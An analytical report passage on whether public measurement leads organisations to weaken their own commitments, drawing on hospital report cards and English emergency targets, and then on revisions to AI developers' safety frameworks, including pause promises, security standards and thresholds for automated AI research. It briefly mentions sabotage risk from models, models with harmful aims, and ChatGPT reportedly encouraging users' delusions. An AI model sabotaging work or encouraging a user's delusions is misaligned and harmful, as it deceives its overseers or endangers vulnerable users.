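Some of the best evidence on withdrawal comes from the American health maintenance organisations mentioned earlier, which are insurers rather than hospitals. The quality scores they sent to their national committee included the share of 13-year-olds who had received all their recommended vaccinations. In the late 1990s an insurer could refuse to have its scores published and still be fully eligible for the committee's accreditation.

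*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) follows the insurers' plans from one year to the next. It ranks the plans on nine measures and compares the bottom third with the top third.

| | Plans that published in 1997 | Plans that published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 329 | 292 |
| Withdrew the following year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
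| Odds of withdrawing, bottom third relative to top third | 3.6 times | 5.7 times |

Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the best plans withdrew, odds 3.6 times as high would mean that about 47% of the worst plans did, rather than 72%.

Just over half of the plans that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to the committee but would not let it publish them, so the expense of collecting data does not explain most of the withdrawals. McCormick and colleagues think these plans most likely withdrew because they feared, or already knew, that they would score badly again. The researchers had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking, and some executives may have distrusted the comparisons because not every plan's data had been audited. The researchers also had to use the previous year's scores, because the current scores of the plans that withdrew were secret. This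 probably understates the link between low scores and withdrawal, since a low-scoring plan that improved had a good reason to keep publishing.

Withdrawals also distort the average. If three plans vaccinate 70%, 50% and 30% of their teenagers, the published average is 50%. If the worst plan withdraws, the average rises to 60%, even though no more teenagers have been vaccinated.

The theory of unravelling predicts that buyers would have punished these plans for no longer publishing their data. The Commonwealth Fund's *Health Plan Quality Data* (2003) describes a separate study by Joseph Thompson and colleagues, which also found a close link between a plan's performance and its willingness to publish. The fund advised avoiding plans that kept their data private. If most employers had followed this advice, withdrawing would have been a poor strategy. But many employers offered only one plan,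 and large employers chose plans mainly on cost.

These results fit the suspicion that the worst performers have the most to hide. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that a severe threat makes poorly regarded firms more open, but the model includes an activist who punishes concealment, and the insurers seem to have faced no one who did that.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad merely for taking difficult cases. But a surgeon who examines a patient may see risks that the adjustment misses.

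Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of them will die. If the state's formula puts the risk for the very ill at only 12%, it predicts 3 deaths, and the surgeon appears 27% worse than expected. The surgeon would match the prediction, on average, by turning the 10 away. But if those 10 patients each have a 35% risk of dying without surgery, 1.5 more people would die on average.

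Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether something like this happened. They used national records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with changes in states that had none. Turning away the sickest patients lowers the death rate after surgery even if nobody benefits, so studying surgical patients alone would have been misleading. The researchers therefore also followed heart attack patients, whether or not those patients later had surgery.

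Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals in the two states did select their patients, performing fewer bypass operations on severely ill people and giving them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The reports also improved the matching of patients with hospitals, which is a benefit if difficult cases go to the hospitals best able to handle them. On balance, though, they found that spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did harm "at least in the short run", but their data cannot show whether later versions did better.

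Publicity seems to have driven both the selection of patients and the improvements. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) compares this study with later work by Chen and Meinecke, and concludes that report cards affect quality and the choice of patients only when the public can see them. Keeping the results private would probably have reduced the selection, but it would also have removed much of the motive to improve.

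New York also published death rates for angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. Some patients who might need it are in cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, and a large share of them die whatever the doctor does. Cardiologists argued that the reports discouraged them from performing angioplasty on these patients. From 2006 the state left patients in shock out of the published results, at first as a trial.

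In 2016 James McCabe and colleagues compared what followed in New York with trends in other states. Doctors in New York became more likely to perform angioplasty on heart attack patients in shock, though they still did so for a smaller share of these patients than doctors in the comparison states. Deaths among these patients fell more in New York than in the other states. Other changes in cardiac care may have contributed, but the timing and the comparison group make this evidence stronger than the evidence from most of the climate cases.

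New York narrowed the scope of its standard, which counts as weakening it under the definitions used for pledges. The change appears to have helped the patients in shock whom it removed from the count. But outsiders could no longer see from the reports how well a hospital treated these patients, and doctors gained a reason to record borderline patients as being in shock.

### Where publication helped and where it did little

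Judith Hibbard and colleagues studied a 2001 report in which an employers' purchasing cooperative in Wisconsin rated 24 hospitals in one part of the state. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other hospitals to receive their own results privately or to receive nothing. The cooperative worked from records of patients' stays, so a hospital could not avoid a bad rating by declining to take part.

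Hospitals in the public report started more projects to improve the kinds of care it covered, especially where they had scored badly. In a follow-up published in 2005, Hibbard and colleagues found that results had improved too, most clearly in obstetrics. The hospitals' market shares hardly changed. Managers therefore seem to have been protecting their hospitals' reputations more than their income, and publicity may lead organisations to try harder even when few customers switch.

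This is some of the strongest evidence that measurement can make organisations try harder. However, the public report covered the hospitals in the cooperative's own area rather than a random selection, so they may have differed from the rest in ways that made improvement more likely.

Publication on a national scale achieved less. Medicare began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart attack and heart failure in 2007 and added pneumonia a year later. Andrew Ryan, Brahmajee Nallamothu and Justin Dimick reported in 2012 that Medicare's public reporting had no effect on deaths from heart attack or pneumonia beyond existing trends, and was associated with a modest reduction for heart failure. In 2016 Karen Joynt and colleagues found that death rates had been falling before Medicare published them and fell more slowly afterwards. This slowdown makes a large benefit unlikely, but it does not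 show that publication did harm, because deaths may have become harder to prevent once hospitals had made the easier improvements.

Managers of a hospital with a poor obstetrics rating can often find something specific to change, but they have less idea what to do about a pneumonia death rate, which depends on many things outside the hospital's control. The difference between Wisconsin and Medicare fits the earlier argument that checking leads organisations to make an effort only where they can manage it and it is likely to work, although the two programmes also differed in size and in how much local attention they received.

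### A government that lowered its own target

In England, the government lowered a health care promise that it had written itself. In 2000 it promised that by the end of 2004 nobody would spend more than four hours in an emergency department before staff admitted, transferred or discharged them. It soon relaxed this to 98% of patients, to allow for those who needed longer for medical reasons.

| When the government or the health service set it | Share of patients to be dealt with within four hours | Deadline |
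|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Everyone | End of 2004 |
| By 2005 | 98% | Continuing |
| June 2010 | 95% | Continuing |
| January 2023 | 76% | March 2024 |
| March 2024 | 78% | March 2025 |
| January 2025 | 78% | March 2026 |
| October 2025 | 82% | March 2027 |

Hospitals as a whole last reached 95% in the summer of 2015. They reached about 74% in March 2024 and 75% in March 2025, missing both interim goals, and stayed at around 75% for the rest of 2025.

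The two large reductions probably had different causes. In 2010 hospitals were still close to 98%, so the government was not escaping an obvious failure. After a change of government, the new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, argued that the target had no clinical justification. That reduction looks like politics, or a sincere disagreement about medicine. By 2023 the health service had missed 95% for more than seven years, so the second reduction looks more like a retreat from a promise it could not keep in the short run. Publishing monthly figures made the failure embarrassing, but the figures had been public for many years before the retreat, during which demand grew, hospitals ran short of beds and a pandemic intervened. Measurement is therefore unlikely to have been the main reason the government set lower goals.

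The government also left the 95% standard formally in place. The interim goals were supposed to lead back towards it, and they have risen since 2023. Karnofsky's argument that people work harder for a goal they believe they can reach would support this approach, since a manager at 74% may take 78% seriously and ignore 95%. But an interim goal is easy to confuse with a permanent one, and the longer the health service fails to approach 95%, the less the official standard means. Because the standard is still published, anyone can work out how far the interim goals fall short of it.

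The health service had also considered replacing the measure. In 2019 it asked 14 hospital trusts (the public bodies that run English hospitals) to test an alternative based on average waits, and these trusts stopped publishing their four-hour results until 2023. The alternative never replaced the target nationally. The government never formally withdrew its four-hour promise, but for those four years patients could not check whether these trusts were meeting it.

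When the target was at its strictest, hospitals could not change it, and some gamed it. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described a system of "targets and terror", in which managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Bevan and Hood argued that the government did too little to verify the figures, so nobody could be sure how much of the reported improvement was real.

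Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated that England's four-hour emergency department target shortened waits for the patients it affected and reduced deaths among them by about 14%. It also led doctors to admit more people to hospital, at considerable expense. A target can save lives even if some hospitals cheat on it and others change their medical decisions to meet it. It is harder to say whether lowering the target led to more deaths, because waits grew for many reasons after 2010.

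### Priorities that English hospitals choose themselves

English hospitals do write one kind of commitment themselves, in the annual Quality Account that the Health Act 2009 requires trusts to publish. In it, a trust sets at least three priorities for improvement in the coming year and describes its progress on the previous year's. A trust might promise to halve the number of patients who fall on its wards, or only to "strengthen its approach to falls".

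*How Do Quality Accounts Measure Up?* (2011), by the health policy charity the King's Fund, examined the first year's accounts. It found that trusts chose very different measures and often gave readers too little to compare them with. This shows how much freedom trusts had, but a single year of accounts cannot show whether they used it to promise less.

The accounts would suit a direct test of whether measurement leads trusts to promise less. A researcher could record each trust's priorities year by year, note which had a number and a deadline, and see what the trust wrote after missing one. If measurement makes trusts promise less, those that missed a numerical priority should be more likely than those that met one to replace it with something vague. Trusts also report against national measures that they cannot edit, so the researcher could check whether a trust's care was getting worse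 or only its promises were getting weaker. However, a trust may replace a priority because it has dealt with the problem, and the pressure to promise less may be slight because few people outside the health service read the accounts.

### How to score a hospital that declines to answer

Leapfrog takes some of its data from the government and some from a free, voluntary survey of hospitals. Until 2024, when a hospital did not complete the survey, Leapfrog filled the gaps with the hospital's older scores if it had them, and otherwise with the average for a comparison group.

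Giving silent hospitals the average score of those that answer can reward silence. Suppose ten hospitals would each get a different score from 1 to 10. If all ten answer, the average is 5.5, so the five lowest gain by going silent. The average of the other five is then 8, so the hospitals scoring 6 and 7 gain by going silent too. This continues until only the best hospital answers. It is unravelling in reverse, and it happens because the rater assumes silent hospitals are as good as the average hospital that answers. Actual participation was high and growing, so clearly many hospitals had other reasons to answer.

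Leapfrog Group's *Final Updates to the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Methodology for Fall 2024* (2024) set out a much harsher rule, under which a hospital with no recent score on four of the measures would receive the points for the lowest category, "Limited Achievement".

| Measure | Top score | Score for a hospital with no recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors order medicines by computer | 100 | 15 |
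| Staff scan bar codes when giving medicines | 100 | 25 |
| Specialist doctors staff intensive care | 100 | 5 |
| Hand hygiene | 100 | 15 |
| Total | 400 | 60 |

Leapfrog's formula in effect applied Milgrom's "extreme skepticism" to hospitals that did not answer its survey. Leapfrog argued that a hospital's choice not to answer "is itself a data point", and that hospitals whose performance had dropped might be skipping the survey for that reason. It found that hospitals that answered only in some years performed worse than those that answered every year. Four commenters supported the plan, four others objected to penalising hospitals for not completing a voluntary survey, and two thought the scores would misrepresent what hospitals were doing. Leapfrog agreed to mark the scores it had filled in.

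Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare sued in 2025. They had stopped answering the survey in 2021, citing the strain of the pandemic. Healthcare Dive reports that their combined score on the four measures was 370 out of 400 in 2021 and 60 under the new rule. Four of the five received at least one F between spring 2024 and autumn 2025. In March 2026 Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that the grades were deceptive and unfair, and that the new method made it "almost impossible" for a hospital that skipped the survey to pass. He also rejected the assumption that hospitals skip the survey to hide poor safety, since it takes a lot of time and they may have other reasons.

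Leapfrog's evidence supports giving hospitals that do not report a below-average score, but it does not show that they belong in the lowest category. A score of 370 from 2021 also does not prove that the five hospitals were still performing well in 2024. Binder (2026), *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, maintains that the trial concerned "one nuance" of the method that was unlikely to have changed the hospitals' overall grades, but the judge thought it mattered a great deal.

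The grades affected patients. *Leapfrog Group's legal battle over hospital report cards* (Southwick, 2026) reports the judge's finding that walk-in visits fell at all five hospitals after the lower grades appeared. If the grades were wrong, some people avoided or delayed care for no good reason. Readers who assume the worst about silence, as the theory of unravelling says they should, can be badly mistaken when the silence has innocent causes.

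The rule may also have worked as intended. Florida's attorney general alleges that participation in the survey rose from 64% to 79% after Leapfrog introduced the rule (*Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals*, 2026). But participation had already grown by 62% over the ten years to 2024, according to the Leapfrog Group, so some of the later rise would probably have happened anyway.

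The injunction stops Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals with assumed values or lowering a grade because a hospital withheld data, as the hospitals' lawyers explain in AmLaw Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Leapfrog went further and stopped grading any hospital that had skipped its last two surveys. WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026) reports that this left about 450 hospitals without a grade in spring 2026. In the autumn Leapfrog graded 2,366 hospitals and listed 447 as "Grade Not Assigned", according to Castro (2026), in *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital*. Hospitals have therefore not stopped answering in large numbers now that withholding data no longer leads to an F, but it is too early to conclude much from this. Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) allowed it to reuse a hospital's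 2024 answers, so a hospital that had only just stopped answering could still get a grade.

Hospitals that don't report still face another kind of consequence. Healthcare Dive reports that after the ruling, Leapfrog put a red hazard symbol and a warning on its website, which the hospitals say defies the injunction.

In June 2026 the trial judge turned down Leapfrog's challenge to his ruling, and the Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief with a federal appeals court on 10 September. On 20 November the attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate case in a state court against Leapfrog and its chief executive, Binder. LaPointe (2026), in *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*, describes Uthmeier's claim that Leapfrog presented unvetted penalties as the work of experts. Uthmeier alleges that Binder approved the new rule without the expert panel's agreement, whereas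 Leapfrog had said in 2024 that the panel advised the change. He also alleges that Binder approved it about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was likely to fall roughly $540,000 short. Leapfrog sells hospitals licences to advertise their grades, for up to $29,900 a year. No court has ruled on the state's case.

### What carries over to self-written promises

The Wisconsin hospitals could respond to a bad rating only by improving or putting up with it, whereas a company measured against its own pledge can also change the pledge. Hibbard's results are therefore good evidence that publicity can motivate effort, but they probably overstate how much effort it would motivate in a company that is free to promise less.

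The evidence on withdrawal applies more directly to companies, since they can leave most voluntary schemes as easily as the insurers did. The insurers lost little by refusing to publish. But nearly all hospitals began to report a set of quality measures after Congress decided in 2003 that those that did not would lose 0.4 percentage points of their annual Medicare payment increase. A modest penalty may therefore be enough to keep organisations in a scheme. It would not stop them from making easier promises, which the hospitals could not do.

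A hospital choosing its patients resembles a company choosing which operations its pledge covers. Dranove and colleagues detected the harm because they followed everyone who might have needed surgery, including people the report cards left out. A researcher could likewise keep counting a mill's emissions after the paper company sells it. New York's experience is a reason not to treat every narrower promise as a retreat, because measuring some cases can lead organisations to handle them worse.

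People who rate promises are less exposed to the legal trouble Leapfrog had. A hospital that ignores a survey may still have excellent hand hygiene, so giving it a low hygiene score for not responding is a guess. A rater who gives a company zero for commitments because it has published no climate target is recording a fact. The rater would be guessing as Leapfrog did only if it also told readers that the company's emissions must be high.

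## How AI developers have revised their safety frameworks

AI developers, unlike hospitals, write their own standards and can change them at any time. Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework by July 2026 and logs its changes, so its revisions are the easiest to follow clause by clause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks less often, but their revisions show some of the same patterns.

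### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety rules. It would test a model every three months, and each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. If a test gave a warning and the next tier of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, it could resume once it had written a better one. Otherwise it had to define the next tier and put its security measures in place before resuming. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised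 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a pause but narrowed it. If a model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic had not finished, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures would work, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would not train an equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. The 2023 text had required that security before Anthropic trained any such model.

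Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept a duty to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match those competitors. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

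In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest of the nine, the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This promise is vague, because outsiders could hardly prove that a company had failed to consider something. That November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

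### From no excuse to a central argument

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic judged the risks of its models against a world without other advanced AI. A footnote ruled out the excuse that competitors' models were already dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. The only exception was the "extreme emergency" described earlier, in which Anthropic promised to consult governments before loosening its rules.

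By version 2.2, the excuse was allowed by a different footnote, which contained the broader escape clause described earlier. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved the argument about competitors from a footnote to the introduction, where it argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. The company had reversed its original position in under two and a half years.

The 2026 text does make the argument harder to use quietly. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to encourage regulation.

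### A missed deadline and a longer interval

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the policy's safety buffer, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

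Anthropic responded by relaxing two of the three rules it had missed. It said the short interval had led to rushed tests, so it doubled the interval to six months. It also said the science could not yet support a precise buffer, so it replaced the numerical buffer with informal estimates. It worked harder at the third rule by starting to track the missing techniques systematically.

Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. But this is the clearest case in its framework of a check followed by a weaker promise. Anthropic measured itself against a precise rule, found a small breach and changed the rule, when it could have allowed itself a few days' grace instead. It also chose to publish what it found.

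The same revision removed fixed tests. Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. From 2024, such a result led only to further testing and faster preparation, and Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This is stricter because it puts the burden of proof on the company, but outsiders no longer have a fixed pass mark to check.

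### Security shortly before it was due

In 2023 Anthropic promised that, under its ASL-3 standard, criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal a model's weights, and that even states could not do so "without significant expense". By version 2.2 of its safety framework, the standard no longer covered states that specifically targeted the company.

Version 2.2 also excluded what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still covered employees without such access. According to Karnofsky, some staff had considered the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders unrealistic in the time available. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on ASL-3 for the first time.

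Anthropic said that the dangers ASL-3 addresses did not require protection against these people. It was mainly concerned that many users would get unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but it was as true in 2024 as in May 2025.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It made the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in discrete levels. The same revision added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, so Anthropic still did some of the defining it had promised. GovAI notes that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards themselves.

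In May 2025, the policy still described the safeguards for its thresholds as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". For the highest research threshold, these included protection against theft by states. Karnofsky already had the doubts described earlier and had begun pushing for a rewrite three months before. Others at Anthropic may have believed the description, but readers could not have known about the disagreement.

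Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned security against states into a recommendation for the whole industry. The policy still promises to maintain the existing ASL-3 protections, but it now sums up the security measures as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Version 2.2 had set criteria for those controls, including audit plans and an expectation that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security.

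### A threshold for AI that does AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds for automated AI research more than any other part of its safety framework. They matter because models that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two capability thresholds for AI research and development. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. A model would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic would then have to meet at least the ASL-4 security standard.

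On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material, and the new policy requires regular Risk Reports. But no rule now requires the company to show that it has reduced this risk to an acceptable level before it continues.

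The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant twice as much progress in AI's overall abilities, not twice as much output from each researcher. The second is easier to reach, because doubling research work does not necessarily double the results.

A further revision, effective from 8 July, covered cases where AI speeds up research that would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose effective compute once grew ninefold a year without help from AI, but would now grow only threefold. If AI tools keep it growing ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold growth also make ninefold. Under the July text, this would not meet the threshold, because progress is no faster than it used to be. To meet it, growth would have to reach 81-fold a year, which is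 two years of growth at the old pace in one.

Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster, and steady growth is not evidence of one. That aim is sensible, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August openly lists the new threshold among its changes to the policy. But the timing was awkward, because the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR considers this "plausible", though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

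Anthropic then declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company bases this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading. A few days earlier, ABC News had reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

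This declaration partly tests Karnofsky's argument that a company will report crossing a threshold more honestly when the consequences are lighter. Under version 2.2, reaching the higher research threshold would probably have meant a long pause. Under the July 2026 version, outside review becomes compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report, and the conditional promises about competitors become relevant. Anthropic declared the crossing based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. However, it did so in a filing to investors, where a misleading statement can lead to legal penalties, so the lighter consequences may not have been the only reason for its honesty.

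### How the new goals have changed

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the non-binding goals that the company introduced in version 3.0 of its safety framework. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it cannot achieve it. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals it has completed or changed, gives some early evidence on this.

Anthropic met one demanding target almost three months early. It had promised an automated jailbreak-finding system that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Across 24 combinations of question and safeguard, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in the other.

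The developer was less successful with its goal of checking that its models follow its published principles. It retired this goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, and admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running one of the promised checks on its training data, because the check found nothing that its other reviews had missed.

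Anthropic was due to finish the first phase of a security project by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it moved it to 30 September so that staff could do more urgent security work. It reports that it then broadly achieved the goal, but did little on the physical security controls the project was supposed to include.

These revisions are mild, and Anthropic explains each one. The archive preserves the old and new wording so that readers can compare them, which most companies with climate targets don't offer. But Anthropic also decides whether it has met each goal, and the phrase "broadly achieved" gives it a lot of discretion.

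### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

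The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion from the areas that could block a release. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. None of these has a threshold that would stop a release. In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI had rated several models medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked them.

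The 2023 text also called for OpenAI to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular misuse, to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new text required such tests only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release, and that the company had left this revision out of its list of changes. This is one of the few times a developer weakened its framework without announcing the change.

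A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are more demanding than those in Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

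Other parts became stronger. The 2025 version explained in much more detail what would count as adequate protection against malicious users, theft and a model with harmful aims of its own. It also required an internal report on whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI kept biological weapons among its main risk areas even though it had warned in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. That July it applied the stronger safeguards to a new product, ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules again, so this comparison of the 2023 and 2025 versions may not describe its current position.

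### Google DeepMind and Meta

In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", without setting an interval against which this could be checked. It also recommended a level of security for each dangerous ability, which it had not done in the first version. But it presented these as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

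In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. The two developers have similar technology and the same competitors, yet they moved in opposite directions on closely related risks, so it is unlikely that researchers had simply found manipulation to be unimportant.

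Meta published its first framework in February 2025. The company promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's critical risk level, and to withhold any that reached the high level. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a danger that people could already create with other tools would not qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI revised stricter frameworks to take their competitors into account, while Meta could include a similar comparison from the start.

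### The changes side by side

The table compares the earliest relevant version of each clause with the latest one described above.

| Developer and clause | Earlier text | Later text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause | Whenever safeguards fall behind | Only in two situations that depend on competitors | Weakened |
| Anthropic: pausing in other cases | Covered by the general promise | "Would strongly consider" it | Blurred |
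| Anthropic: competitors' conduct | No excuse except in an extreme emergency | A central part of the reasoning, with board approval | Weakened |
| Anthropic: interval between tests (2023 to 2024) | Three months | Six months | Weakened |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security | Some protection even against states | Excludes states that target the company and staff with access to weights | Weakened |
| Anthropic: protections already in place | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better | Kept |
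| Anthropic: security against states | Required at the highest research threshold | Recommended to the industry | Dropped as a promise |
| Anthropic: entry-level researcher threshold | Requires an affirmative case | Absent | Dropped |
| Anthropic: public reporting | Test results where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months, with some outside review | Strengthened |
| OpenAI: persuasion | Could block a release | Left to other policies | Dropped (relocated) |
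| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned models | General | Only if OpenAI will release the weights | Weakened |
| OpenAI: competitors' conduct | No such clause | May justify lower requirements | Weakened |
| OpenAI: detail on safeguards | Brief | Extensive | Strengthened |
| Google DeepMind: interval between tests | Sixfold growth or three months | "Regularly" | Blurred |
| Google DeepMind: manipulation | Absent | Included | Strengthened |

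The rows are not equally important, so a simple count would be misleading. A longer interval between tests matters much less than the loss of a general promise to pause.

Some revisions also broadened a clause in one respect and narrowed it in another. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons to cover more weapons but require a more capable model. The February version covered weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, and the July version added those that could do about as much. In February the model only had to be able to "significantly help" a skilled team, but by July it had to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

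Anthropic has also strengthened some of its oversight rules and weakened others. In April 2026 the company gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July its policy began requiring it to disclose each redaction in its public reports. It also stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

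The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion about pauses across the industry. Its AI Safety Index of July 2026 reports that four developers had weakened or removed commitments to pause. The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents and a survey of companies, and a panel of outside experts grades each company. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development, so it has a reason to treat any softer wording about pauses as serious. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But anyone can check its claim about pause commitments against the published texts, whereas the grades depend more on judgement. Anthropic also acknowledges the change in its own case.

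### Rules for models that became more detailed

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, may be a counterexample. OpenAI revised it in October 2026, and failures it had observed in its models may have led to more detailed rules. A year earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged some users' delusions. In both cases, a check that went badly would have led to a more specific promise, the opposite of what the first view predicts.

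The Model Spec differs from a safety framework in ways that could explain this. It mostly sets rules for the models, and OpenAI does not have to stop training or selling a model that breaks one. OpenAI also uses the Spec to guide training, so vague rules would be less useful to it. Evidence of failure may well lead a developer to add detail when it needs precise wording for its own purposes and a broken rule does not force it to halt anything. A promise to pause does require the developer to halt work, and the developer does not need precise wording in that promise for its own purposes.

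### Difficulty, checkability and timing

If measurement made developers promise less, they should have been quickest to remove promises that were both hard to keep and easy to check. Difficulty did matter, since Anthropic dropped its promises of a general pause and of security against states, but kept the ASL-3 protections it could manage and easier measures such as an officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches.

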